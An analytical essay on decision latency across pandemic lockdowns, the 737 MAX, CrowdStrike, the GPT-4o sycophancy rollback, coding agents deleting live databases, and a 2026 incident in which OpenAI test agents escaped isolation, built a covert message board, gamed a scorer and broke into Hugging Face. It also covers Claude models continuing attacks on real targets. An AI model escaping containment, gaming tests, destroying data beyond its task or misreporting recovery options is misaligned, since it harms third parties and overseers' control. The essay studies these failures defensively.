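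| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths by 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March, as happened | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Starting the lockdown a week later would have caused about 84,000 more deaths, nearly four times as many as starting it a week earlier would have prevented. The lockdown's end date mattered much less. Lifting it two weeks earlier would have added an estimated 9,400 deaths by December, and the range for that estimate included no increase.

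The inquiry's summary said that modelling had "established" the reduction in deaths. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* called this wording overconfident. The regulator had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the calculation moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definite but stood by Hallett's conclusion, which rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

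The regulator's correction matters less for decision latency than for judging what the legal order achieved by itself. The government was late with the voluntary measures too, and the estimate of 23,000 deaths covers the whole delay.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimated a larger effect. Locking down a week earlier would have reduced confirmed cases by 74% and deaths by 34,000, and the lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69. By the delay formula given earlier, a 74% fall from one week corresponds to a doubling time of 3.6 days, while the fall in deaths that Knock and colleagues found corresponds to about 7.6 days. In both models a week made a large difference, but the estimates of its size differ, and no experiment can settle which is right.

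### The timing of restrictions in the United States

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, asked the same question about America. They modelled all 3,142 US counties, with people carrying the virus between them as they commuted and travelled. The model allowed for unrecorded infections, and they adjusted it to match each county's reported cases and deaths from 21 February to 3 May 2020. This let them estimate how quickly the virus was spreading in each county on each day.

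For the counterfactual, they took the sequence of transmission rates that began on 15 March, when restrictions were spreading across the country, and started it one or two weeks earlier. They filled the gap at the end with the rates for 3 May. The version they released that May gave these results for deaths up to 3 May:

| Measures start | Deaths avoided, United States | Deaths avoided, New York area |
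|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 35,287 (54%) | 18,543 (86%) |
| Two weeks earlier | 58,332 (89%) | 21,319 (98%) |

New York would have gained the most from acting a week earlier, because the virus was spreading so quickly there. More than half of the deaths avoided would have been in that metropolitan area.

They also simulated what would happen if every county relaxed its restrictions on 4 May and reimposed them two or three weeks later. Reported cases kept falling for almost two weeks after the relaxation because of the lag between infection and diagnosis. A government watching those figures would have thought the relaxation was safe while infections were already rising. Waiting three weeks to respond instead of two added about 32,000 deaths by 1 July.

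### Objections to the timing studies

People might not have responded in the same way if the measures had come a week earlier, as they do in the model. Many Americans had begun to stay at home before any order because they had seen the news from Italy or New York. By 8 March they had seen less of that news, and some would probably have ignored the advice. Pei, Kandula and Shaman acknowledged that compliance might have lagged and called their assumptions idealised. In Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, reviewers of the early version added that the study treated all the measures as one package, so it could not show which of them mattered, and that its results applied mainly to dense cities.

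These studies therefore can't separate the effect of government orders from the effect of people's own caution. *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany* simulates the country in 2021 and suggests that neither official measures nor voluntary caution alone would have been enough to break the waves of infection. This doesn't make early warnings less valuable, because people who react to deaths are reacting to infections from weeks before. Their caution also comes late unless somebody gives them a reason to start sooner.

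An earlier lockdown might only have postponed some deaths rather than preventing them. Knock and colleagues noted that the second wave could have been larger, because fewer people would have been immune, unless the government had also brought its autumn measures forward. Postponing infections would still have been very valuable, since Britain began vaccinating people that December.

The strongest reason for caution was the harm done by the restrictions. Hallett listed the damage to children, mental health and people whose other illnesses went undiagnosed. The University of Colorado's *Social distancing plus vaccines prevented 800,000 COVID deaths, but at great cost* weighs benefits against harms in a similar way for the United States. Most outbreaks also do not become pandemics. According to a book extract in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), SARS killed 774 people before it ended,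 and bird flu in Vietnam the following year never got much beyond 100 cases. A government that closed schools for every such warning would do great harm and soon lose the public's trust.

That is a stronger argument for cheap early measures, such as more testing and a written plan for restrictions, than for waiting until March. A government can abandon such measures if the outbreak dies out. Hallett argued that if the voluntary restrictions had started earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably avoided, so the delay caused some of the lockdown's harm.

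Governments had little reason to wait for the sake of quasi-option value (the benefit of learning more before making an irreversible decision), because they could lift restrictions later but could not reverse deaths. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* adds that when an epidemic grows as fast as Covid-19 did, there is effectively no time to learn before deciding. Governments can impose strong restrictions first to gain time for learning.

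### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose of the aircraft was too high. Software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

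Boeing and an airline crew had both seen signs of the danger before the first crash. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds, and it left MCAS out of their manuals. The night before the first crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot riding in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that MCAS used to move part of the tail, and they landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that they did not report everything that had happened, and the next crew took off without the full account.

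After the crash, the warning quickly reached the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. On 7 November, nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to recognise the problem and switch off the motor. In early December its analysts estimated that, without a software fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which they expected to reach 4,800 aircraft over some 45 years. The agency evidently believed the warning, and the delay came at the last stage, in deciding what to do about it.

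The FAA chose to rely on the directive until Boeing could change the software. Boeing told American Airlines pilots in November that the change might take as little as six weeks. Lion Air's maintenance had also been poor, so the first crash looked partly like one airline's problem. Grounding the aircraft would have been disruptive and expensive.

The risk estimate looked tolerable over a short period. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 45 years is one crash per 14,400 aircraft-years of service. In the 132 days between the two crashes, the fleet grew from about 250 to nearly 390 aircraft and accumulated about 115 aircraft-years of service. At the estimated rate, the chance of a second crash over those 132 days was around 1%, or closer to 2% if the fleet averaged 2,400 aircraft over the 45 years instead of 4,800.

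But the estimate depended on how pilots would behave. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said in December 2019 that the FAA had assumed 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and respond in time. By the time of the analysis, two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. If half of all crews failed, the expected number of crashes would be 50 times higher, and the chance of a crash within 132 days would be about one in three. Two cases are too few to give a reliable rate, however, and neither crew had read the directive. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, as the directive instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand, and they appear to have switched the motor on again.

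China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and the European regulator followed a day later. On 12 March the FAA still said it had found no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage showed similarities between the two flights. The Chinese and European regulators had stopped flights until the aircraft could be shown to be safe, while the FAA had waited for evidence that it was unsafe. The repair might have taken six weeks, but it took two years, and the grounding in the United States lasted until November 2020.

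### Growing and constant hazards

Covid-19 grew while governments waited, but the danger on each 737 MAX flight stayed about the same. The total danger rose only as Boeing delivered more aircraft. Each flight was another trial with a small chance of disaster. If the chance of a crash in any one week is p, the chance of at least one crash in n weeks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to np while np is small. The table compares a hazard with a 1% weekly chance of a crash, a figure chosen for illustration, with an epidemic that starts at 100 cases and doubles every week.

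| Delay | Constant hazard: chance of a crash | Growing hazard: number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1% | 200 |
| 4 weeks | 4% | 1,600 |
| 10 weeks | 10% | 102,400 |
| 19 weeks | 17% | 52 million |

Most of the harm from the growing hazard comes at the end of the delay, while the constant hazard adds about the same risk every week. Stopping the constant hazard at any point prevents all of its remaining harm.

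This makes a constant hazard less urgent but easier to neglect. No week is much worse than the one before, so there is never an obvious time to stop. Weeks without an accident are also weak evidence of safety. Suppose a regulator thinks an aircraft is equally likely to be safe or to have a 1% chance of crashing each week. After 19 weeks without a crash, the probability that it is dangerous has fallen only from 50% to 45%.

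British ministers received stronger evidence every few days, and eventually it left them little choice. But the FAA could expect almost no new evidence from flights until another aircraft crashed. If grounding the fleet was right in March 2019, it was probably right in December 2018 too, unless the agency had good reason to think the software fix was close or that the directive would work.

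## Undoing automated mistakes: CrowdStrike, GPT-4o and deleted databases

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash, but repairing it took far longer. Stopping a failure and repairing it are separate problems in software too. A software company can often withdraw a faulty product within hours by sending out a replacement. This works well when the fault is on the company's own servers, but badly when it has left a customer's computer unable to start. A replacement also can't reverse a decision somebody has already made because of the fault.

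### The CrowdStrike update

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 that made Windows computers crash, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports 3,000 cancelled flights, 11,800 delayed ones, cancelled surgeries and disruption at emergency call centres.

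The update was a file of patterns for Falcon to look for, not a new version of the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare. The company's tests and its first four updates of this type all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. One of the new patterns in July required a specific match in that field. When Falcon tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the file because it was built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values.

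CrowdStrike had a corrected file ready by 05:27, but many of the crashed machines couldn't download it. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early in the start-up process so that it can catch malicious programs that also load early. An affected computer could therefore get stuck in a loop:

1. The computer started and loaded Falcon.
2. Falcon read the faulty file, which was still on the disk.
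3. Windows crashed, and the computer restarted.

A computer could recover if it connected to the internet and downloaded the corrected file before the next crash. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart their machines on a wired network, because a cable connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, somebody had to delete the file by hand, and a machine with an encrypted disk might also need a recovery key. Computers that were switched off for those 78 minutes were unaffected. The update went out just after midnight in New York, so a laptop shut down there for the night was safe.

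CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. It reported that 97% of Windows machines running Falcon were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, nearly 11 days after the update. The repair had taken about 200 times as long as withdrawing the update. These percentages make the repair look more complete than it was, because they include machines that never crashed. If a tenth of the machines had crashed, 97% online would mean that three in ten of those were still down. The 99% figure is more reassuring, because the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

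Withdrawing an update takes the same effort however many machines have it, but the work of repairing machines by hand grows with their number. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million machines would take 2.1 million hours, which fits PYMNTS's report that companies spent millions of hours on the problem.

### What a staged release would have changed

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group first and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike already did this with new versions of Falcon itself, and it let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it sent pattern files to all customers at once.

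Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the July file to a random 1% of the 8.5 million machines and waited an hour before sending it to the rest. At most 85,000 machines would have crashed in that hour. If q is the probability that somebody or something halts the release in time, the expected number of disabled machines is

85,000 + (1 − q) × 8,415,000

| Chance of halting the release in time | Expected number of disabled machines |
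|---|---|
| 0% | 8,500,000 |
| 90% | 926,500 |
| 99% | 169,150 |
| 100% | 85,000 |

A reliable halt matters more than a small first group. If the chance of halting is 90%, halving the first group saves about 38,000 machines on average, while raising the chance to 99% saves about 757,000.

People alone might not have halted the release in time. Even with computers failing around the world, CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to identify and withdraw the faulty file, 18 minutes longer than the example allows. But a release can be halted before anyone has diagnosed the fault. A circuit breaker could stop it whenever more than, say, 1% of the first group (850 machines) stopped responding. The July fault would probably have tripped the breaker quickly, because a machine crashed the next time Falcon used the new patterns.

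A staged release, like the lifeboats in Dulac and colleagues' example, doesn't require anyone to foresee the particular accident. But it catches only faults that show up during the wait. CrowdStrike had used a staged release for the version of Falcon that contained the miscount, but the fault didn't show up then because no pattern used the 21st field until July.

Waiting also leaves most customers without protection against new attacks for longer. An hour's delay would have been far too long against the Slammer worm, though few attacks spread that fast. Updates are far enough apart to allow an hour's test between them. CrowdStrike still released 10 to 12 a day after the outage, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024), or about one every two hours.

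CrowdStrike now releases pattern files in stages, to successively larger groups, and gives customers more control over when they receive them, Adam Meyers told Congress on the company's behalf (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024). CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* quotes Meyers as saying that the company now treats such files "as code". CrowdStrike also changed Falcon to check that a value exists before reading it. This check may be the better safeguard against the same mistake, because a bad file would no longer crash even the first group's computers.

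### Withdrawing a model that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. They began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because they were trying not to cause new problems. The episode lasted about five days.

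Users didn't have to repair anything, because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI still had the previous version and knew it worked, whereas the software Knight Capital's engineers restored in 2012 was the faulty version. A company that has published a model's weights can't replace everyone's copy.

OpenAI had first tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares reactions to the new and old versions, and the users seemed to like it. This was a kind of staged release, which would have worked for the CrowdStrike file because a crashed computer stops responding. But a user who enjoys flattery gives the model a thumbs-up, so this harm improved the measurement OpenAI was using to look for problems. A larger or longer trial might only have made the company more confident in the update.

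The same kind of feedback had helped cause the problem. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes to memory and data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

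OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good too, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but their warning was vague. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results with users and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

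OpenAI has promised to block future releases over problems like this even when the metrics look good. This will sometimes delay a harmless update. A company that can roll back within a day may be tempted to release the model anyway and see what happens. That is reasonable only if little irreversible harm can occur before the rollback.

The rollback restored the old model but could not reverse what people had done on the new one's advice. Nobody has measured how many people made harmful decisions because of the update, but if one in 100,000 of OpenAI's 500 million weekly users did, that would be 5,000 people. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user testing the model pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. A person who really had the disorder might have acted on the reply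 before OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

### Coding agents that deleted live databases

Coding agents can do damage without anyone following their advice. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing what they want. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr lists the loss as 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and given eleven warnings in capital letters, but the app used a single database for testing and live data, and the agent still had permission to change it.

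When asked about recovery, the agent said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Posts reproduced by LatestLY show that Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already said that a rollback covered database changes, but according to SaaStr the agent had no access to it. The agent's false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up.

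The agent's other statements about the deletion are also weak evidence. Fortune (2025) quotes it as writing that it had destroyed "months of work in seconds", but the app was nine days old. The agent also attributed the deletion to panic. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for its actions whether or not the explanation is true.

The second case involved PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups stored alongside it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described how it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

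1. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a block of storage, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do so it needed an access token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider.
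4. The agent sent one deletion request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

Crane published this account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

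Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reported that the company had later recovered the database with all the customer's data. Tom's Hardware also reported an apparently full recovery. The deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of a disaster, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used.

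Neither deletion caused a lasting loss of the original data, so these cases are poor evidence that agents have already done irreversible harm on a large scale. But PocketOS had not known that Railway might have another copy, and recovering the database did not undo the disruption to Saturday's rentals.

### Safeguards that work without fast people

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had taken only nine seconds. Companies therefore need safeguards that limit the damage before anyone notices it.

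One option is to delay the deletion. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it. Requests sent directly by a program, as the agent's was, took effect at once. Railway has now extended the delay to those requests too. The delay would have given Crane 48 hours to stop the deletion, and raising the alarm took ten minutes. Railway only has to store the data for two more days. However, if a deletion is requested on a Friday afternoon, the delay ends on Sunday afternoon, so a company that closes for the weekend could still lose everything before anyone returns.

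A delay on deletion also doesn't help if an agent fills a database with wrong information instead of deleting it. To undo this, a company needs a history of the data. Replit lets customers restore a live database to a chosen moment in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan. This period is the response window, so a customer on the cheaper plan who notices an error eight days later can't undo it this way. The database company Neon, which supplies Replit's rollback system, describes how it can restore an app's code and data to the same moment. Restoring only one could leave the app with code that doesn't match its data.

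To be independent of the data they protect, backups should be on different storage and require different credentials. If the live data and the backup each have a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000, provided that the two losses are independent. But if one command can delete both, the chance of losing everything to such a command is the same as with no backup. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as its data.

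Keeping a backup with another company is safer still. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, including its copies in more than one Google region. UniSuper also had backups with another company. Even so, members could not see their balances for a few weeks, because a backup protects the data but doesn't get the systems running again by itself.

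Limiting an agent's permissions works no matter how fast the agent acts. If PocketOS's token had allowed changes only to web addresses, Railway's system would have refused the request to delete a volume. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit tokens like this one. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and tended to give them more access than necessary. They agree that the token had much more power than its purpose required. After the Lemkin case, Replit gave each app separate databases for testing and live data, and it now restricts agents to the test database by default.

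Both Lemkin and Crane had relied on instructions to limit their agents. Crane's project rules and Cursor's own rules forbade destructive actions that nobody had requested, and the agent carried one out anyway. Crane concluded that such rules are only advice, and that the systems receiving an agent's commands have to enforce the limits. Two cases can't show how often agents break their instructions, because people rarely write about it when an agent obeys. But an agent that sends thousands of commands can delete a database by breaking a rule once, so even a low rate of violations is a good reason to enforce the limits through permissions.

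Crane also wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. This would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if the owner had read the message carefully. People who receive many such requests tend to approve them without much thought, so companies should reserve confirmations for rare and serious actions.

### How prepared companies are to recover

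There is little evidence about how many companies have such safeguards or have tested them. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a survey of 25 technology and security leaders, only four of whom had tested how they would handle an incident involving AI or an agent. theCUBE Research conducted the survey for an AI security summit run by its parent company, SiliconANGLE Media, which had an interest in the subject and also published the article. The sample is so small that, even if it were random, the true share of companies that had run such a test could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%.

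None of the 19 respondents whose companies were already using agents let the agents take high-risk actions without a person's involvement. Crane also had a rule against destructive actions, but such rules protect a company only if the agent lacks the permissions to break them.

Eleven of the 25 acknowledged that they could not fully reconstruct what their agents had done across different systems. Restoring an agent to an earlier version does not reverse the payments it has made or the records it has changed, so the company needs a list of those actions before it can correct them. Without one, it may have to choose between leaving the agent's mistakes in place and restoring the last backup, which would also erase all the correct work done since then.

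## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found and stopped a large group of AI agents in its systems without knowing whose they were. A week later OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. They had been taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI when they got past the network isolation around the test and entered Hugging Face's systems.

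OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before this, the first more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives the times of most events, often to the minute, so readers can measure how long each warning went unused.

### What the agents were trying to do

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI agent can attack software using a specified flaw. A successful agent obtains a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test with some of its usual safeguards switched off, to find out what the models could do without them. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

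Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the records of about 1,300 agents on behalf of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. Each agent was instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

But no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and many of these were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, the reward hacking that Vaid studied. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages inside an internal service. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on this improvised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

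The agents gained nothing from the attack. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and could have got full marks by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents entered Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool the scorer.

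Both companies had first thought the agents were trying to get the answers, as OpenAI (2026) wrote in its statement of 21 July. Wijk and colleagues had more of the agents' written reasoning, so their account is probably more accurate. But there was far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and they warn that its summaries may have been too charitable.

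Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but carried on anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase joined in. These agents had already sought out the board, so the figure doesn't apply to agents in general.

### From the first sign to the last shutdown

The table counts days from 11 July, when the agents first obtained internal data from one of Hugging Face's production servers.

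| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | −46 | Agents in training reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal OpenAI team notices such activity |
| 27 June | −14 | A security alert leads staff to the test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | −7 to −5 | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service; staff find a break-in and rebuild the service |
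| 7 July | −4 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | −3 | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | 0 to 2 | Agents are inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | 8 | An alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | 9 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and takes its first containment measures |
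| 21 July | 10 | OpenAI announces its part in the incident |
| 29 July | 18 | OpenAI shuts down the last related copy of the model |

OpenAI had 46 days between the first sign, on 26 May, and the break-in. The alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the first sign. For the first 43 days, somebody at OpenAI had already noticed that agents were doing things they were not supposed to do. For the last eleven and a half, the agents' renewed internet access went undetected. Most of the delay therefore came from failures to understand what had been noticed or to pass it on.

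### What happened to each warning

The observation in May failed at the third stage of decision latency because it did not reach anyone who would act on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or see its significance. Yet May was the best time to act. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference, shows that OpenAI began training a new and highly persistent model on 11 June, 16 days after the first unauthorised internet access. That model could read the messages earlier models had left.

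OpenAI found that training then reinforced this kind of behaviour. If staff had closed the channel before 11 June, the model would have had less chance to learn to use it. Closing it later could erase the messages, but neither that nor starting a new conversation would remove what the model had learned.

Responders got further with the alert of 27 June, which came the day after agents had gained administrator access to the internal service. They traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but they still let the test run.

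OpenAI does not explain this advice. One possible reason is that in a test of hacking ability, hacking looks like a sign that the test is working. But stopping would only have delayed an experiment, whereas FirstEnergy's operators would have had to black out part of a city. So OpenAI's staff would have been right to stop even if the chance of serious harm was small.

The responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt service online five and a half hours later. They also blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. This was a good response to a software fault, but the agents still tended to look for another way out. They had internet access again 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

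Detection then failed too. No alert led OpenAI to the renewed activity until 12:03 on 19 July, more than eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face. That alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had exposed its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison recounts that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because an intruder had used them, and that OpenAI then realised both companies were investigating the same incident.

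The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* questioned whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's work. OpenAI probably would have, since its own alert led it to the credentials, but by then the agents had been locked out of Hugging Face for a week.

OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert of 19 July. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an internal store. They also took control of one of the underlying machines and created an administrator account.

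These decisions look worse in hindsight than they may have at the time, because a large AI company runs many experiments and most odd behaviour in them is harmless. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day before OpenAI announced its part in the incident, it had described pausing a different unreleased model after that model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. So OpenAI was willing to interrupt its research, at least when the people in charge recognised the problem.

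### How Hugging Face detected and stopped the agents

Hugging Face had much less time. The agents got their first internal data at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and went from running commands on one machine to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, 57 and a half hours after the first data left. By then the security team had cut off their network access.

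According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found the intrusion using a language model that sorts through its security records to separate real signals from everyday noise, and several signals taken together revealed the attack. noze's later *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the company's own reconstruction, which found that several security tools had detected something while the attack was under way. But nobody combined the signals or raised their priority in time, so no urgent alert went out.

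This was damaging because it happened over a weekend. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, beginning with the agents' preparations on 9 July. The agents took 7,677 of these on Saturday, about one every 11 seconds, and had taken 94% of the total by the end of Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

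Luck also helped limit the harm. Wijk and colleagues found that at about 01:30 on Sunday many of the agents stopped at once, including the ones that had been coordinating the attack. An outside process had probably shut them down, but apparently not in response to the attack. Activity had therefore fallen sharply before Hugging Face acted. But the remaining agents were still copying source code early on Monday, so the lockout did prevent further harm.

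The investigators then needed to understand thousands of commands, many of them disguised. They first sent the material to leading commercial AI models, which refused much of the work. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) names the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Their safeguards block requests that contain real attack code, and could not tell a victim studying an attack from someone preparing one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the evidence from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of days.

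The refusals slowed the diagnosis, but Hugging Face has not published by how much. Such refusals are hard to avoid in an emergency because an attacker can claim to be a victim. A provider can check a company's identity beforehand and give it fuller access, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. Hugging Face advises having a capable model set up and tested before an incident.

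### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July, and on 27 July it notified its testing partner and began contacting the three organisations. The earliest incident had gone unnoticed for between 12 and 16 weeks because nobody had been looking, although a search found it in about a day. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the test records as the tests ran would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

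The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, so a person reading a random sample would almost certainly have missed them. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the activity, which suggests that a developer can't count on a victim being as alert as Hugging Face.

In one incident, a model published a harmful software package on a public site where programmers download code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that checks such packages for malicious code. The package collected the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into its systems. The site's automatic security checks removed the package long before Anthropic knew about it. This contained the spread but did not help the 15 systems that had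 already run the package.

OpenAI's agents overcame a barrier to get out, but in Anthropic's case, the company and its partner had left internet access open by mistake. They had told the models that they had no internet access, so the models took real companies for part of the exercise, at least at first. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values.

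That is reasonable for much of what happened, but one model, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real but did not stop. Another, Mythos 5, suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it was not. Only the newest, an unreleased research model, stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic hopes that newer models behave better, but says that three separate incidents are too few to establish that they do.

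### A rule to pause within 30 minutes

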